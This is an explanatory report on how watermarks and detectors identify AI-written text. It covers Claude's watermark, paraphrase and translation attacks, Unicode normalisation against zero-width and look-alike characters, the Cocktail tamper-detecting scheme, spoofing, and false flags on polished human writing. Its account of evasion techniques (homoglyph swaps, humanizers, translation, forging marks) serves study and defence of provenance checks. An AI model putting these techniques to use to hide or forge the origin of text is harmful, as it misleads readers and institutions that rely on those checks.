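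Some newer designs tie the mark to meaning. Schäfer and colleagues' watermark gives words with similar meanings similar scores, even across languages. At its stronger setting, its detector caught 54.3% of paraphrased texts, 52.1% of German translations and 29.9% of French ones, again at a threshold set on unchanged English. The mark also lowered quality somewhat. A language model that compared marked with unmarked texts preferred the unmarked ones by about 11 percentage points, compared with almost no difference for SynthID-Text. *DenMark* (2026) reports about 95% detection after translation into Chinese and back, but for diffusion language models, which fill in and refine many words at a time instead of writing from left to right. The rate could well be lower for ordinary chatbots, or for text that stays in Chinese.

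### Claude's watermark

Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in August 2026 to comply with European law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text. When several words would serve equally well, a key and the few preceding words determine which one the model uses. The watermark adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user. Anthropic applies it worldwide, in new models from launch and in older ones as it adds support.

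The mark survives copying and pasting. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of it in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the mark may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrase or translation, or when someone mixes the text into other writing. Neither document gives a detection rate for any of these changes. Published tests of SynthID-Text suggest what to expect, but Anthropic's texts, settings and threshold may differ from those in the tests.

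Anthropic remarks that it is arguable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated, but this is hard to accept for translation. A French version of Claude's report may share no words with the English and still contain all of Claude's analysis. A client who paid a consultant to do the analysis personally would still have a complaint.

Some of Claude's text carries little of the mark even before anyone rewrites it. This includes short or factual passages and most computer code, which has to be exact, although comments in the code can carry the mark. Developers who use Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the older models, can also adjust how much randomness goes into its choice of words, and Anthropic warns that settings other than the defaults may make the mark unreliable. A developer who changes a setting to get more varied product descriptions may therefore weaken the mark for an innocent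 reason.

Few people can run the check. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Companies may use it if they have to check marks on their own Claude output to meet legal duties. Everyone else can use a free tool that checks only the signed metadata in files. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) noted in late November that most people still could not test a text. The consultant's client would probably have to find an eligible organisation willing to run the check.

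Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model watermarks its text, as distinct from checking a particular text for a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a model in public use, describes such a test for green lists. The tester controls the sentence just before the model's answer, asks the model to choose from a set of words, and checks whether its choices shift with that sentence as a green list would make them shift. The model must be truly uncertain about these choices, because a watermark has little effect on a near-certain one. The test can also mistake some ordinary preferences for a watermark.

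### When a person's text carries the mark

The same mechanism can put a mark on text whose ideas are entirely human. When Claude translates, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark just as an essay by Claude would. If a student writes a history essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the university may well find the mark. The flag would be correct as evidence that Claude processed the text, but it would be a false positive if the university took it to mean that Claude wrote the essay. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because the translation can score as high as anything Claude composed.

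Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that communications staff who use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could give it an AI signature. The signature's strength depends on how many words Claude chooses. Anthropic says the few corrections made in proofreading may not be enough to register.

The green-list example shows how this depends on length. Suppose a 300-word text would score 6.9 on average if Claude freely chose every word. If Claude chooses only 5% of the words, the average score is about 0.35, which no checker would notice. At 30%, it is about 2.1, still below the threshold of 4. But in a 1,100-word essay, the same 30% would raise the average to about 4. If two students asked for the same degree of polishing, the one with the longer essay would be more likely to be flagged. Claude's mark is not a green list, so the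 exact lengths would differ, but Anthropic confirms that confidence grows with length.

Formatting is a less certain case. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reasons that if Claude restructures a human document by writing it out again, the result can carry the watermark, but if Claude only adds headings or converts the file, there may be no new text to hold one. That follows from how such watermarks work, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. The same analysis cites researchers at ETH Zurich who forged watermarks on human-written text for less than $50, succeeding more than 80% of the time against schemes previously thought secure. Someone could therefore forge a positive result to make an innocent writer look guilty.

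Anthropic states that its check cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". A university that permits AI polishing but not AI writing therefore cannot enforce its rule with the watermark alone, even if the check makes no errors.

### Whether any watermark can resist all rewriting

Better engineering can raise the detection rates in these tests, but there is a theoretical limit. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks, which only have to resist a specified set of changes, from strong ones. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can erase without clearly lowering the quality of the text. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

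- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make random changes that keep the quality reasonably often, and a long series of such changes leads fairly quickly to a text that no longer depends on where the series began.

In the proof, only a small share of all the good answers to a prompt can be marked, or the checker would flag too many innocent texts. An attacker who moves at random from one good answer to another for long enough will therefore almost certainly end up at an unmarked one. The attacker does not need to know the key or even which watermark the developer used, and can use weaker models than the one that wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three watermarks. On the green-list watermark, it lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, with only a slight loss of quality as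 judged by GPT-4.

The result guarantees a text of equal quality but not one with the same meaning, which limits how far it applies to rewriting. For a student, a different essay that would earn the same grade is good enough. But the consultant's report must keep its figures and recommendations, so many of the texts the attack could produce would be useless to him.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them weaker in practice than in theory. In 4,555 trials, language models compared a heavily altered text with two possible originals. Between them, they identified the right one every time, even after hundreds of changes, so the changes had not erased the traces of the original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% on a standard measure of agreement with people. Attacks guided by such a judge removed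 the watermark 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time when people checked that the quality had survived.

Those percentages will probably change. Zhang and colleagues argued that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improve, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025. Their attack is slow and has to pass a quality check at every step, but in the tests by Schäfer and colleagues, the watermark check missed more than half of the SynthID-Text passages after a single request for a paraphrase, and nearly all of them after a request for a French translation.

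## Separating harmless formatting from real edits

Translation permanently removes a watermark, but other changes keep every word and alter only the characters that a computer stores. A program can undo most of these changes before a monitor scores the text, in a step called normalisation. A reader could see most of the remaining edits, and a newer kind of watermark can show whether anyone made them.

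### Cleaning a text before scoring it

Computers store each character as a number from the Unicode standard, and look-alike letters such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" have different numbers. Zero-width characters are invisible to readers, and web pages usually display several spaces in a row as one. A detector works from the stored characters, so if someone inserts a zero-width space into the word "report", the detector receives odd fragments instead of one common word, and its score may change a lot.

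Part of the remedy is NFKC, a standard procedure that replaces typographic variants with plain characters (Unicode Consortium, *Unicode Normalization Forms*, 2025). A no-break space becomes an ordinary space, the joined "ﬁ" becomes two letters, and "¼" becomes "1/4". NFKC does not change zero-width spaces or Cyrillic letters, so these need separate steps. The table follows one sentence through four steps, with the unusual characters named in braces.

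| Step | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Before | The {joined fi}nal re{zero-width space}port w{Cyrillic a}s{space}{space}late |
| Remove zero-width characters | The {joined fi}nal report w{Cyrillic a}s{space}{space}late |
| Replace look-alike letters | The {joined fi}nal report was{space}{space}late |
| Apply NFKC | The final report was{space}{space}late |
| Collapse repeated spaces | The final report was late |

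Shill and Nandi tested this kind of cleaning by inserting zero-width characters into human-written and AI-written texts, cleaning the texts, and running nine detectors without changing their thresholds. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters that were in the original. All nine detectors then caught as many AI texts as they had before the insertion.

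Cleaning also prevented false accusations. One of the nine, a log-likelihood detector, averages how probable each word is under a language model. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, it flagged 98.5% of human texts containing the inserted characters. After cleaning, it flagged 1.0% of them.

Look-alike letters were a little harder to reverse. Replacing them with ordinary letters restored only 31% of those documents exactly, mainly because the replacement table covered the Greek capital that resembles "I" but not the Cyrillic one. Detection still recovered to at least 86% of its original level. Collapsing repeated spaces brought every detector back to at least 90% of its original level, but raised one detector's false-positive rate on ordinary human text.

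Cleaning can't undo synonym substitutions. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document, and cleaning restored none of the originals. A program can't detect from the edited text that "large" has replaced "big", because both are ordinary words.

### Why a larger table of look-alikes did worse

Shill and Nandi's table pairs 47 look-alike characters with the letters they resemble. They also tried the full Unicode list, which has 1,861 such pairs. On RAID, a public collection of human and AI-written texts, the small table reversed 99.3% of the swapped letters and the full list reversed 99.9%. But the full list altered 15.3% of documents that nobody had tampered with, compared with 2.8% for the small table. The full list also raised the false-positive rate on untouched human text for four of the nine detectors, while the small table raised it for none.

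The full list maps many characters to the same letter, sometimes the wrong one. For example, a look-alike capital "I" is converted to a lower-case "l", so "It" can become "lt". The detector then scores a misspelling that the writer did not make. Shill and Nandi had also set their thresholds on uncleaned text. An operator who sets the threshold on cleaned text might avoid some of these false flags, but would have to test that.

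The blogger paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that Unicode's list of confusable characters exists to catch things like a username that imitates "admin" with a Cyrillic letter, and that the standard itself advises against using the list for normalisation. Because the list and NFKC give different results for 31 characters, the order in which they are applied can also affect the cleaned text.

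### Hidden characters as evidence of purpose

Many of the characters that normalisation removes have ordinary uses. The examples below come mainly from two Unicode Consortium documents, *Special Areas and Format Characters* and *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025).

| Character | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Shows where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words |
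| Zero-width non-joiner | Keeps letters apart in Persian, where one of these characters turns "names" into "a letter" |
| Zero-width joiner | Joins letters in some South Asian scripts, including in the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka |
| Zero-width no-break space | Marks the start of a file |
| Soft hyphen | Shows where a long word may be divided |
| No-break space | Keeps two words on the same line |

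Copying a paragraph from a web page can bring invisible characters along with it. read262's *Unicode Format-Control Characters*, a copy of part of the JavaScript standard, notes that joining two files can leave a start-of-file marker in the middle of the text. Look-alike characters also have innocent uses. The 47-pair table changes a Greek alpha to an "a", which repairs a disguised word but is wrong in a physics formula.

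Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word, are weak evidence of evasion. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 texts, 100 of them from people who swap letters to evade it, and 2.8% of the others contain a look-alike for ordinary reasons. A rule that treated every look-alike as evasion would catch the 100 evasive texts but also flag about 277 innocent ones. Eighty Cyrillic letters scattered through English words are much harder to explain innocently, though the sender may still have copied the text from someone else.

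Normalisation destroys this evidence, so an operator should normalise a copy for scoring, keep the original, and record what the program removed. Keeping the original also preserves meaning that normalisation can lose. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because the difference between a superscript and an ordinary digit can matter. Shill and Nandi tested only English. A monitor that strips every zero-width character from Persian text will change some of the words before scoring them.

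### Semi-fragile watermarks for images

Researchers who work on images have long had to separate harmless processing from real edits. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) traces digital watermarking to a 1954 patent for hiding an identification code in music. A watermark that proves ownership has to survive copying and editing, but one that proves a picture is unaltered has to break when the picture is edited. *FaceSigns* (2022) explains that changing a single bit of a picture with a fragile watermark is enough to make it fail the check.

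That is too strict for everyday use, because websites and phones routinely compress pictures. Digital signatures, which certify the exact data in a file, have the same weakness. *Semi-Fragile Image Authentication based on CFD and 3-Bit Quantization* (2016) notes that JPEG compression can make a signature fail. Engineers therefore developed semi-fragile watermarks, which are meant to survive compression but break when someone alters what the picture shows. For example, the method in *Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection* (2021) computes a mark from the picture and a key. The mark stays readable after JPEG compression, and if someone has edited the picture, the checker maps the altered regions.

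A picture can also carry two watermarks. *Of-SemWat* (2025) describes EditGuard, which combines a robust watermark with a semi-fragile one and uses damage to the second to locate edits. *VeriOrigin* (2026) adds an exact check for files that have not been compressed. If a picture has been compressed, its watermark can still identify the source and show where someone altered it.

A semi-fragile watermark responds to changes in an image's pixels, whatever the reason for them, but some of this literature classifies those changes by motive. *Semi-fragile Tamper Detection and Recovery based on Region Categorization* (2018) calls compression an "unintentional" attack and cropping an "intentional" one, and defines a semi-fragile mark as one that survives the first kind and breaks under the second. Yet a newspaper may crop a photograph to fit a column, and a forger may compress one to hide signs of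 tampering.

### Altering a text while keeping its watermark

A watermark that survives editing can make a model appear to have written something it did not. Suppose a chatbot writes that a medicine is safe for children, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". Nearly all of the watermark remains, so the check attributes the altered advice to the chatbot. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. In an example from *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), someone adds hate speech to a company's watermarked text, which damages the company's reputation. *DualGuard* (2025) explains that this attack differs from forging a watermark on new text because the attacker does not have to learn how the watermark works.

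An image watermark can be designed to survive compression but break under forgery, because compression changes almost every pixel slightly, while a forger usually changes one region a lot. This method does not carry over directly to text, where the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. A forger may be able to reverse a sentence's meaning just by adding "not", while a copy-editor may change fifty words without affecting the meaning.

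Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, use a simpler standard, treating any change that normalisation removes as harmless and any other change as an edit.

### How Cocktail works

A scheme called Cocktail puts two signals into every token. It shares its name with a method from 2000 that paired a robust mark with a fragile one in images.

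1. The developer keeps two secret keys, one for a robust signal and one for a fragile signal.
2. Before the model writes each token, a program normalises the text so far. It removes invisible characters, applies NFKC, replaces look-alikes, converts capitals to lower case and collapses spaces.
3. The program combines the robust key with the preceding token only, and the fragile key with the whole text so far. It uses the results to draw up green lists for each signal.
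4. The program adjusts the model's probabilities in 30 rounds, each with a new green list from one of the two signals. The model then picks a token.
5. To check a text, someone with both keys normalises it in the same way, rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens for each signal.

The adjustment is a version of the SynthID-Text tournament. In each round, a word's probability is multiplied by 1 + g − q, where g is 1 for a green word and 0 for any other, and q is the total probability of all green words. Suppose the model gives "large" 60% and "big" 40%. If only "big" is green, the round lowers "large" to 36% and raises "big" to 64%. If only "large" is green, it rises to 84%. If both words are green, or neither is, nothing changes. These four cases are equally likely, so "large" still averages 60%.

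The checker calculates a z-score for each signal as it would for an ordinary green list, except that each token counts once for every round the signal uses. The two scores together give one of three verdicts.

| Robust score | Fragile score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above its threshold | Above its threshold | Intact |
| Above its threshold | At or below its threshold | Tampered |
| At or below its threshold | Ignored | No-Watermark |

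The checker reads the robust score first because a low fragile score could mean either that someone edited the text or that it never had a watermark.

The robust signal depends on a short stretch of text, so changing one token damages its evidence only at that token and the next. The fragile signal depends on a long stretch, so the same change damages its evidence at that token and every later one. Changing the tenth token of 200 therefore removes about 95% of the fragile signal. Feng and colleagues also tried shorter stretches for the fragile signal. It exposed only 7% of edited texts when it depended on the last 40 characters, and 88% when it depended on the last 200.

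In one example, changing nine words out of 200 turned a cheerful passage about wearing your best swimsuit in Miami into a gloomy one ("best" became "worst", for instance). The robust score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, but the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78, and the verdict changed from Intact to Tampered. Replacing 81 letters of the original passage with look-alike characters changed neither score, and the verdict stayed Intact.

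### How well it catches edits

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on two small language models and two sets of prompts, with 500 texts for each combination. They set the fragile threshold so that 1% of unedited watermarked texts fell below it, and the robust threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts exceeded it. They also varied how many of the 30 rounds went to each signal. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four combinations.

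| Test | 15 robust, 15 fragile | 20 robust, 10 fragile | 24 robust, 6 fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit exposed after a reversal of sentiment | 98.9–100% | 97.4–99.4% | 95.7–98.3% |
| Edit exposed after replacing 5–10% of tokens | 98.1–99.8% | 90.5–99.7% | 89.5–99.0% |
| Watermark still found after paraphrase | 78.9–82.0% | 80.6–90.8% | 83.1–92.4% |
| Watermark still found after translation into French and back | 84.0–93.2% | 86.3–96.2% | 88.7–97.4% |

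Cocktail detected edits in 89.5% to 100% of the lightly edited texts. Four single-signal watermarks detected them in at most 23.1%, because they are designed to change little when someone edits the text. Giving more rounds to the robust signal generally helped the watermark survive paraphrase and made edits slightly harder to detect.

The high detection rates apply to edits spread through a text. Replacing 5% of 300 tokens makes 15 changes. If these are placed at random, the first falls on average at about the 19th token, and almost all of the fragile signal comes after it. A single altered figure near the end of a report would be much harder to detect, and Feng and colleagues did not test that case. They suggest scoring the last part of a text separately, but leave this to future work.

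The paraphrase test was also fairly mild. The program changed a text's wording or its order, but not both, and SynthID-Text survived 84.8% to 91.2% of the time, far more often than in the tests with stronger rewriting described earlier. A full rewrite by a current chatbot or a one-way translation would probably lead to a No-Watermark verdict for many more Cocktail texts. The report from Lyon would most likely get that verdict whether the assistant or the consultant had translated it.

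Normalisation has to happen both when the model writes the text and when someone checks it. With 30% of eligible letters replaced by look-alikes and no normalisation, the checker found the watermark in only 33.6% of texts and labelled all of those Tampered. Normalising only at the check raised detection to 99.6%, but the checker still labelled 38.3% of the texts Tampered because normalising had altered some of the model's own characters. With normalisation at both stages, the checker found every watermark and wrongly reported tampering in 1% of texts. A developer can help an existing robust watermark by normalising texts before the check, but has to build a fragile one on normalised text from the start.

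An earlier scheme called Bileve, which uses a digital signature to detect edits, had a similar problem. It signs the ID numbers of the first 44 tokens, but a checker given the finished text may split the same words into different tokens. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the signature check failed on 91.1% of texts that nobody had changed.

### What "Tampered" means

The word suggests misconduct, but the verdict means only that the text carries the model's robust signal and probably differs from what the model wrote. "Edited" would be a fairer label. The verdicts below follow from Cocktail's design, assuming the answer is long enough to score. Feng and colleagues tested only some of these changes.

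| Change to a watermarked answer | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the font or the line breaks | Intact |
| A copy-editor corrects a spelling mistake in the first paragraph | Tampered |
| A forger adds "not" to the first paragraph | Tampered |
| A colleague puts "Dear all" above the answer | Tampered |
| Pasting the answer into another program removes the asterisks that marked bold type | Tampered |
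| A journalist accurately quotes only the second half | Tampered |
| A forger deletes the warning in the last paragraph | Intact |
| Someone translates the whole answer into French | No-Watermark |

The greeting and the quotation are labeled Tampered because the fragile signal at each token depends on everything before it. Deleting the ending doesn't change the earlier text, so the remaining tokens still match. An operator who relied only on these verdicts would suspect the journalist and clear the forger who removed the warning.

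Normalisation creates another gap. NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10⁹" becomes "109", and a forger who changed a billion to 109 would probably still get Intact. The checker also could not distinguish the two Persian words that differ only by a zero-width character. As with a detector, the list of harmless differences has to suit the language and subject of the texts.

A text labeled Tampered may not have been written by the model. Outsiders could forge the robust signal, which depends on only one preceding token. Feng and colleagues expect the fragile signal to be much harder to copy. If they are right, a person's essay with a forged watermark would be labeled Tampered. That is better for the writer than Intact, but a university that read Tampered as "AI-written, then edited" would still accuse an innocent person.

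A watermark could instead react only to changes in meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* describes a 2025 method that trains a model to respond to edits that distort the meaning and ignore those that preserve it. Earlier methods that compared whole sentences often missed edits that reversed the meaning by changing a few words. For images, *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection* (Kim, Baek and Park, 2026) describes a watermark that stores a 100-bit summary of the original content. A checker can compare this summary with the current image and report whether the image has moved towards violent or sexual content.

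A text watermark of this kind would not flag a copy-editor who corrects spelling, but would still flag a forger who adds "not". However, an editor who corrects a false claim also changes the meaning, and the consultant in Lyon wants his translation to preserve the meaning.

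## What rewriting does to detectors, on human and machine text

A watermark check looks for a pattern that a developer deliberately added to the text, but a detector can rely only on language models' habits of wording, many of which people share. Rewriting can therefore hide machine text or make a person's text look machine-written.

### How detectors score a text

Probability-based detectors run a text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is. After "The committee will meet again next", a model might give "week" a probability of 40% and "fortnight" 0.5%. The log-likelihood detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities, so a text full of choices like "week" scores as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with alternatives a model might have written in the same places. Binoculars uses two related models and compares how improbable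 the text is under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model.

Trained detectors learn from examples labelled as human or machine. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero work mainly this way. RADAR, a research detector, was trained against a paraphrasing program that produced texts to fool it.

The two kinds of detector respond differently to the same edit. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of machine texts that Binoculars detected fell from 74% to 30%, because a synonym is usually less probable than the model's original word. RoBERTa, a trained detector, fell only from 23% to 17%, but it had detected few texts to begin with.

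### Changing the human texts as well

Most tests of robustness rewrite the machine texts and compare them with untouched human ones. Shill and Nandi apply each change to both. Let S be a detector's score, H and M the human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after change a. They calculate two versions of AUROC:

One-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

Two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

The one-sided figure is the probability that a changed machine text scores above an untouched human text. The two-sided figure is the probability that a changed machine text scores above a human text changed in the same way. The two-sided figure is closer to what a conference needs if most of its reviewers use a grammar tool.

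The study covers nine detectors, seven probability-based and two trained. It draws 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two public collections, RAID and DetectRL, and applies 11 kinds of change to the RAID texts and seven to the DetectRL texts. For each detector, Shill and Nandi used half of the unaltered human texts to set a threshold that 1% of them exceeded, then checked it on the other half. On RAID, the Binoculars threshold flagged 6 of the 720 human texts in the second half and 531 of the 720 machine texts. They kept each threshold fixed when the texts were changed, as an operator would.

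*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had already shown that AI polishing gets human text flagged, but it left the machine texts unchanged and chose its thresholds for accuracy. When only one kind of text is changed, a tester can mistake a general rise in scores for better detection. The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and change. On the two-sided measure, no combination showed a significant gain, and 93 showed a significant loss.

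### Why AUROC can rise while detection falls

The paraphrasing test used DIPPER, a program that researchers built in 2023 to reword whole passages. These are the results for Binoculars on RAID.

| Measure | Before paraphrase | After paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided AUROC | 0.854 | 0.935 |
| Two-sided AUROC | 0.854 | 0.81 |
| Machine texts caught (TPR) | 74% | 68% |
| Human texts flagged (FPR) | 1% | 14% |

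A tester who reported only the first row would conclude that paraphrasing helps the detector. The invented scores below, which use a threshold of 0.60, show how the rows are related.

| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human, untouched | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 |
| Human, paraphrased | 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.58, 0.68 |
| Machine, untouched | 0.15, 0.25, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Machine, paraphrased | 0.45, 0.52, 0.56, 0.65, 0.70 |

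Before paraphrasing, the machine text scores higher than the human text in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.72, and three of the five machine texts exceed the threshold of 0.60. Paraphrasing the machine texts narrows the spread of their scores. The two lowest rise above nearly all the untouched human texts, which lifts the one-sided AUROC to 0.96. But one of the three texts that exceeded the threshold drops below it, so the detector now catches two. Paraphrasing raises the human scores too. When both sets are paraphrased, the AUROC is only 0.68, and one innocent writer's text exceeds the threshold.

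Shill and Nandi found the same two effects in the real scores. DIPPER made the machine scores more uniform and moved the human scores towards the machine end. The version of Fast-DetectGPT that uses the GPT-Neo model flagged 20% of the paraphrased human texts. The log-likelihood detector flagged almost none, but it caught only 6% of the paraphrased machine texts, down from 21%.

They also tried paraphrasing as a defence, reasoning that an evader can't control what somebody else's paraphraser will write. They had a program paraphrase every incoming text five times and scored the results. This made detection worse. With Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on texts that nobody had altered, because the paraphraser overwrote much of the difference between human and machine wording.

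### Ordinary and purpose-built paraphrase

Shill and Nandi conclude that a single ordinary paraphrase no longer defeats most detectors, but that rewriting designed to evade detection still does. They rely on other studies for the second claim. In one, a paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning to avoid detectors cut the average detection rate to 0.1%, at thresholds meant to flag 1% of human texts.

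The first half is roughly right for DIPPER. On RAID, five of the nine detectors still caught at least 80% as many machine texts as before, though three caught fewer than half as many. On DetectRL, five detectors caught the paraphrased texts more easily, and Binoculars rose from 73% to 78%.

Ordinary rewriting can also make a detector miss most machine text, so an operator can't assume that only purpose-built tools do this. Translating the DetectRL texts into another language and back cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 73% to 9%, and none of the seven probability-based detectors caught more than 9%. RADAR still caught about 43%, the same as before translation, but it also flagged 37% of the human texts that had been translated the same way.

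Both collections are in English and date from 2024, and many of the models that wrote the machine texts are older. Shill and Nandi found that the choice of model usually mattered more than any edit. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly, but had an AUROC of 0.43 on texts that MPT, an older model, generated by choosing words partly at random. Detectors can also fail on newer models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of the rewrites by one new version but only 3.8% of those by the next, Muse-Glimmer. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

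### Polished peer reviews

In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Saha and colleagues measured how often detectors flag text from people who follow a polishing rule. They started with 3,499 peer reviews of papers from 2013 to 2017, before chatbots were in use, and had language models write or rewrite reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. The table shows the share of reviews that three of the five detectors labelled as AI-written. It covers the harder of two test sets, which used five models and at least four prompts for each kind of review.

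| Review | What the model received | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No model involved | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Polished | A person's full review, to improve its grammar, flow and clarity | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Expanded | The main points of a person's review, the paper and the conference's guidelines | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Generated with advice | The paper, the guidelines and tips on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
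| Generated | The paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

A polishing rule permits the first two kinds. The other two detectors, Binoculars and log-likelihood, flagged at most 0.1% of polished reviews but missed more than half of every forbidden kind.

The commercial detectors can also label a review "Mixed", which the table counts as not flagged, and this favours the reviewers. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of polished reviews "Human", so a conference that treated "Mixed" as a violation would accuse the authors of the other 89.5%. Pangram labelled 74.7% "Human". Under a complete ban on AI use, polished reviews labelled "Human" would count as misses.

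The averages combine very different results for different polishing models. GPTZero flagged 1.3% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 9.2% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. Results also depended on the instructions. If the reviewer attached the paper, didn't ask for the content to stay the same, or set a generous word limit, the model sometimes added its own criticisms, and in the worst case Pangram labelled about 20% of the results as AI. The reviews behind the 3.1% had none of these problems, and when Saha and colleagues checked the flagged ones by hand, they found no new technical content.

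They tried other kinds of help with Pangram:

- Grammarly, a proofreading program: after they accepted every suggestion in 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI".
- Translation: they put English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one program and back with another, to imitate a reviewer who writes in another language. Pangram labelled at least about 1% as AI in every combination, and 4.5% in one of them.
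- Personal style: when the polishing request also asked for British English, short sentences, and no semicolons or em-dashes, the share was 2.4%.

A rule that allowed only Grammarly-style corrections might therefore be enforceable, though 100 reviews are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1% or 2%.

The study's figure of 2,250 wrongful accusations, 3% of a conference's 75,000 reviews, would be right only if every reviewer used AI to polish their review. Suppose that 60% write unaided, 30% polish with AI and 10% have AI compose the review. Pangram would then wrongly flag about 700 polished reviews, while GPTZero would wrongly flag about 765 polished reviews and 450 written without AI. Pangram would also catch about 7,300 of the 7,500 forbidden AI-composed reviews, so about one in eleven of its accusations would be false. If only 1% of reviewers had AI compose their reviews and 30%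 still polished, nearly half of Pangram's accusations would be false.

These rates are for texts of about 350 words and don't apply to a whole paper. In 2026, one track of the NeurIPS conference rejected 178 submissions partly because Pangram had flagged a large share of the passages in each. If errors in different passages were independent, a paper that AI had only polished would almost never have half its passages flagged. But Saha and colleagues caution that an author's style could cause the same error in many passages, and their reviews are too short to show whether it does.

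### Humanized reviews

Saha and colleagues also ran 2,000 reviews through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. Some were fully AI-written, and others were polished human reviews, included to simulate a cautious reviewer trying to avoid a false flag. The table gives the share labelled "AI" in the easier test set.

| Detector | AI-written, before | AI-written, after | Polished, before | Polished, after |
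|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 100% | 44.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 65.6% |
| Three open-source detectors | 51–100% | 0% | 0–2.6% | 0% |

GPTZero kept most of its detection rate, but the cautious reviewer's risk rose from 3% to almost two thirds. Pangram labelled another 48.2% of the humanized AI reviews "Mixed", so it would still have caught 92.8% of them under a complete ban.

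Detectors did much worse in a second study of the same humanizer, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), which used abstracts of published papers. Pangram and GPTZero each flagged less than 4% of the AI rewrites after they were humanized. The newer study used a later version of Pangram, a particular setting of the humanizer and a different kind of text, and any of these could explain the gap. Neither result reliably predicts how detectors will do against future humanizers. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning.

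Karr and colleagues also disagree with Saha and colleagues about polishing. They had a model refine abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and Pangram then flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%, though neither had flagged any of the originals. Much of the difference probably comes from the request. Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human, required at least some changes, and did not limit the model to correcting grammar. They also counted any score of 0.5 or more as a flag, while Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI". Both groups could describe their texts as "polished by AI", yet one rate is about twenty times the other. In Arabic, *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that a commercial detector wrongly flagged 8% of human articles before polishing and about 88% after light polishing by either of two models.

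### The type of edit and the amount

*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the share of a text edited by AI is enough to predict what a detector will do. Models edited human essays, news articles, government reports and abstracts in eight stages, from 15% of the sentences to all of them, with one kind of edit at each stage. Detection often dipped at the fourth stage, where the model had edited half the sentences and the task was to shorten them.

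They ran further tests to separate the effect of shortening from that of the share of sentences edited, holding one fixed and varying the other. With the same share edited, shortened text was generally harder to detect than paraphrased or expanded text. The pattern was clearest when language models judged the text, and some existing detectors did badly whatever the edit. This is probably because shortening mostly deletes words, while expansion adds words the model has chosen. The assistant in Lyon, who asked a chatbot for one page, therefore made the kind of edit that is generally hardest to detect.

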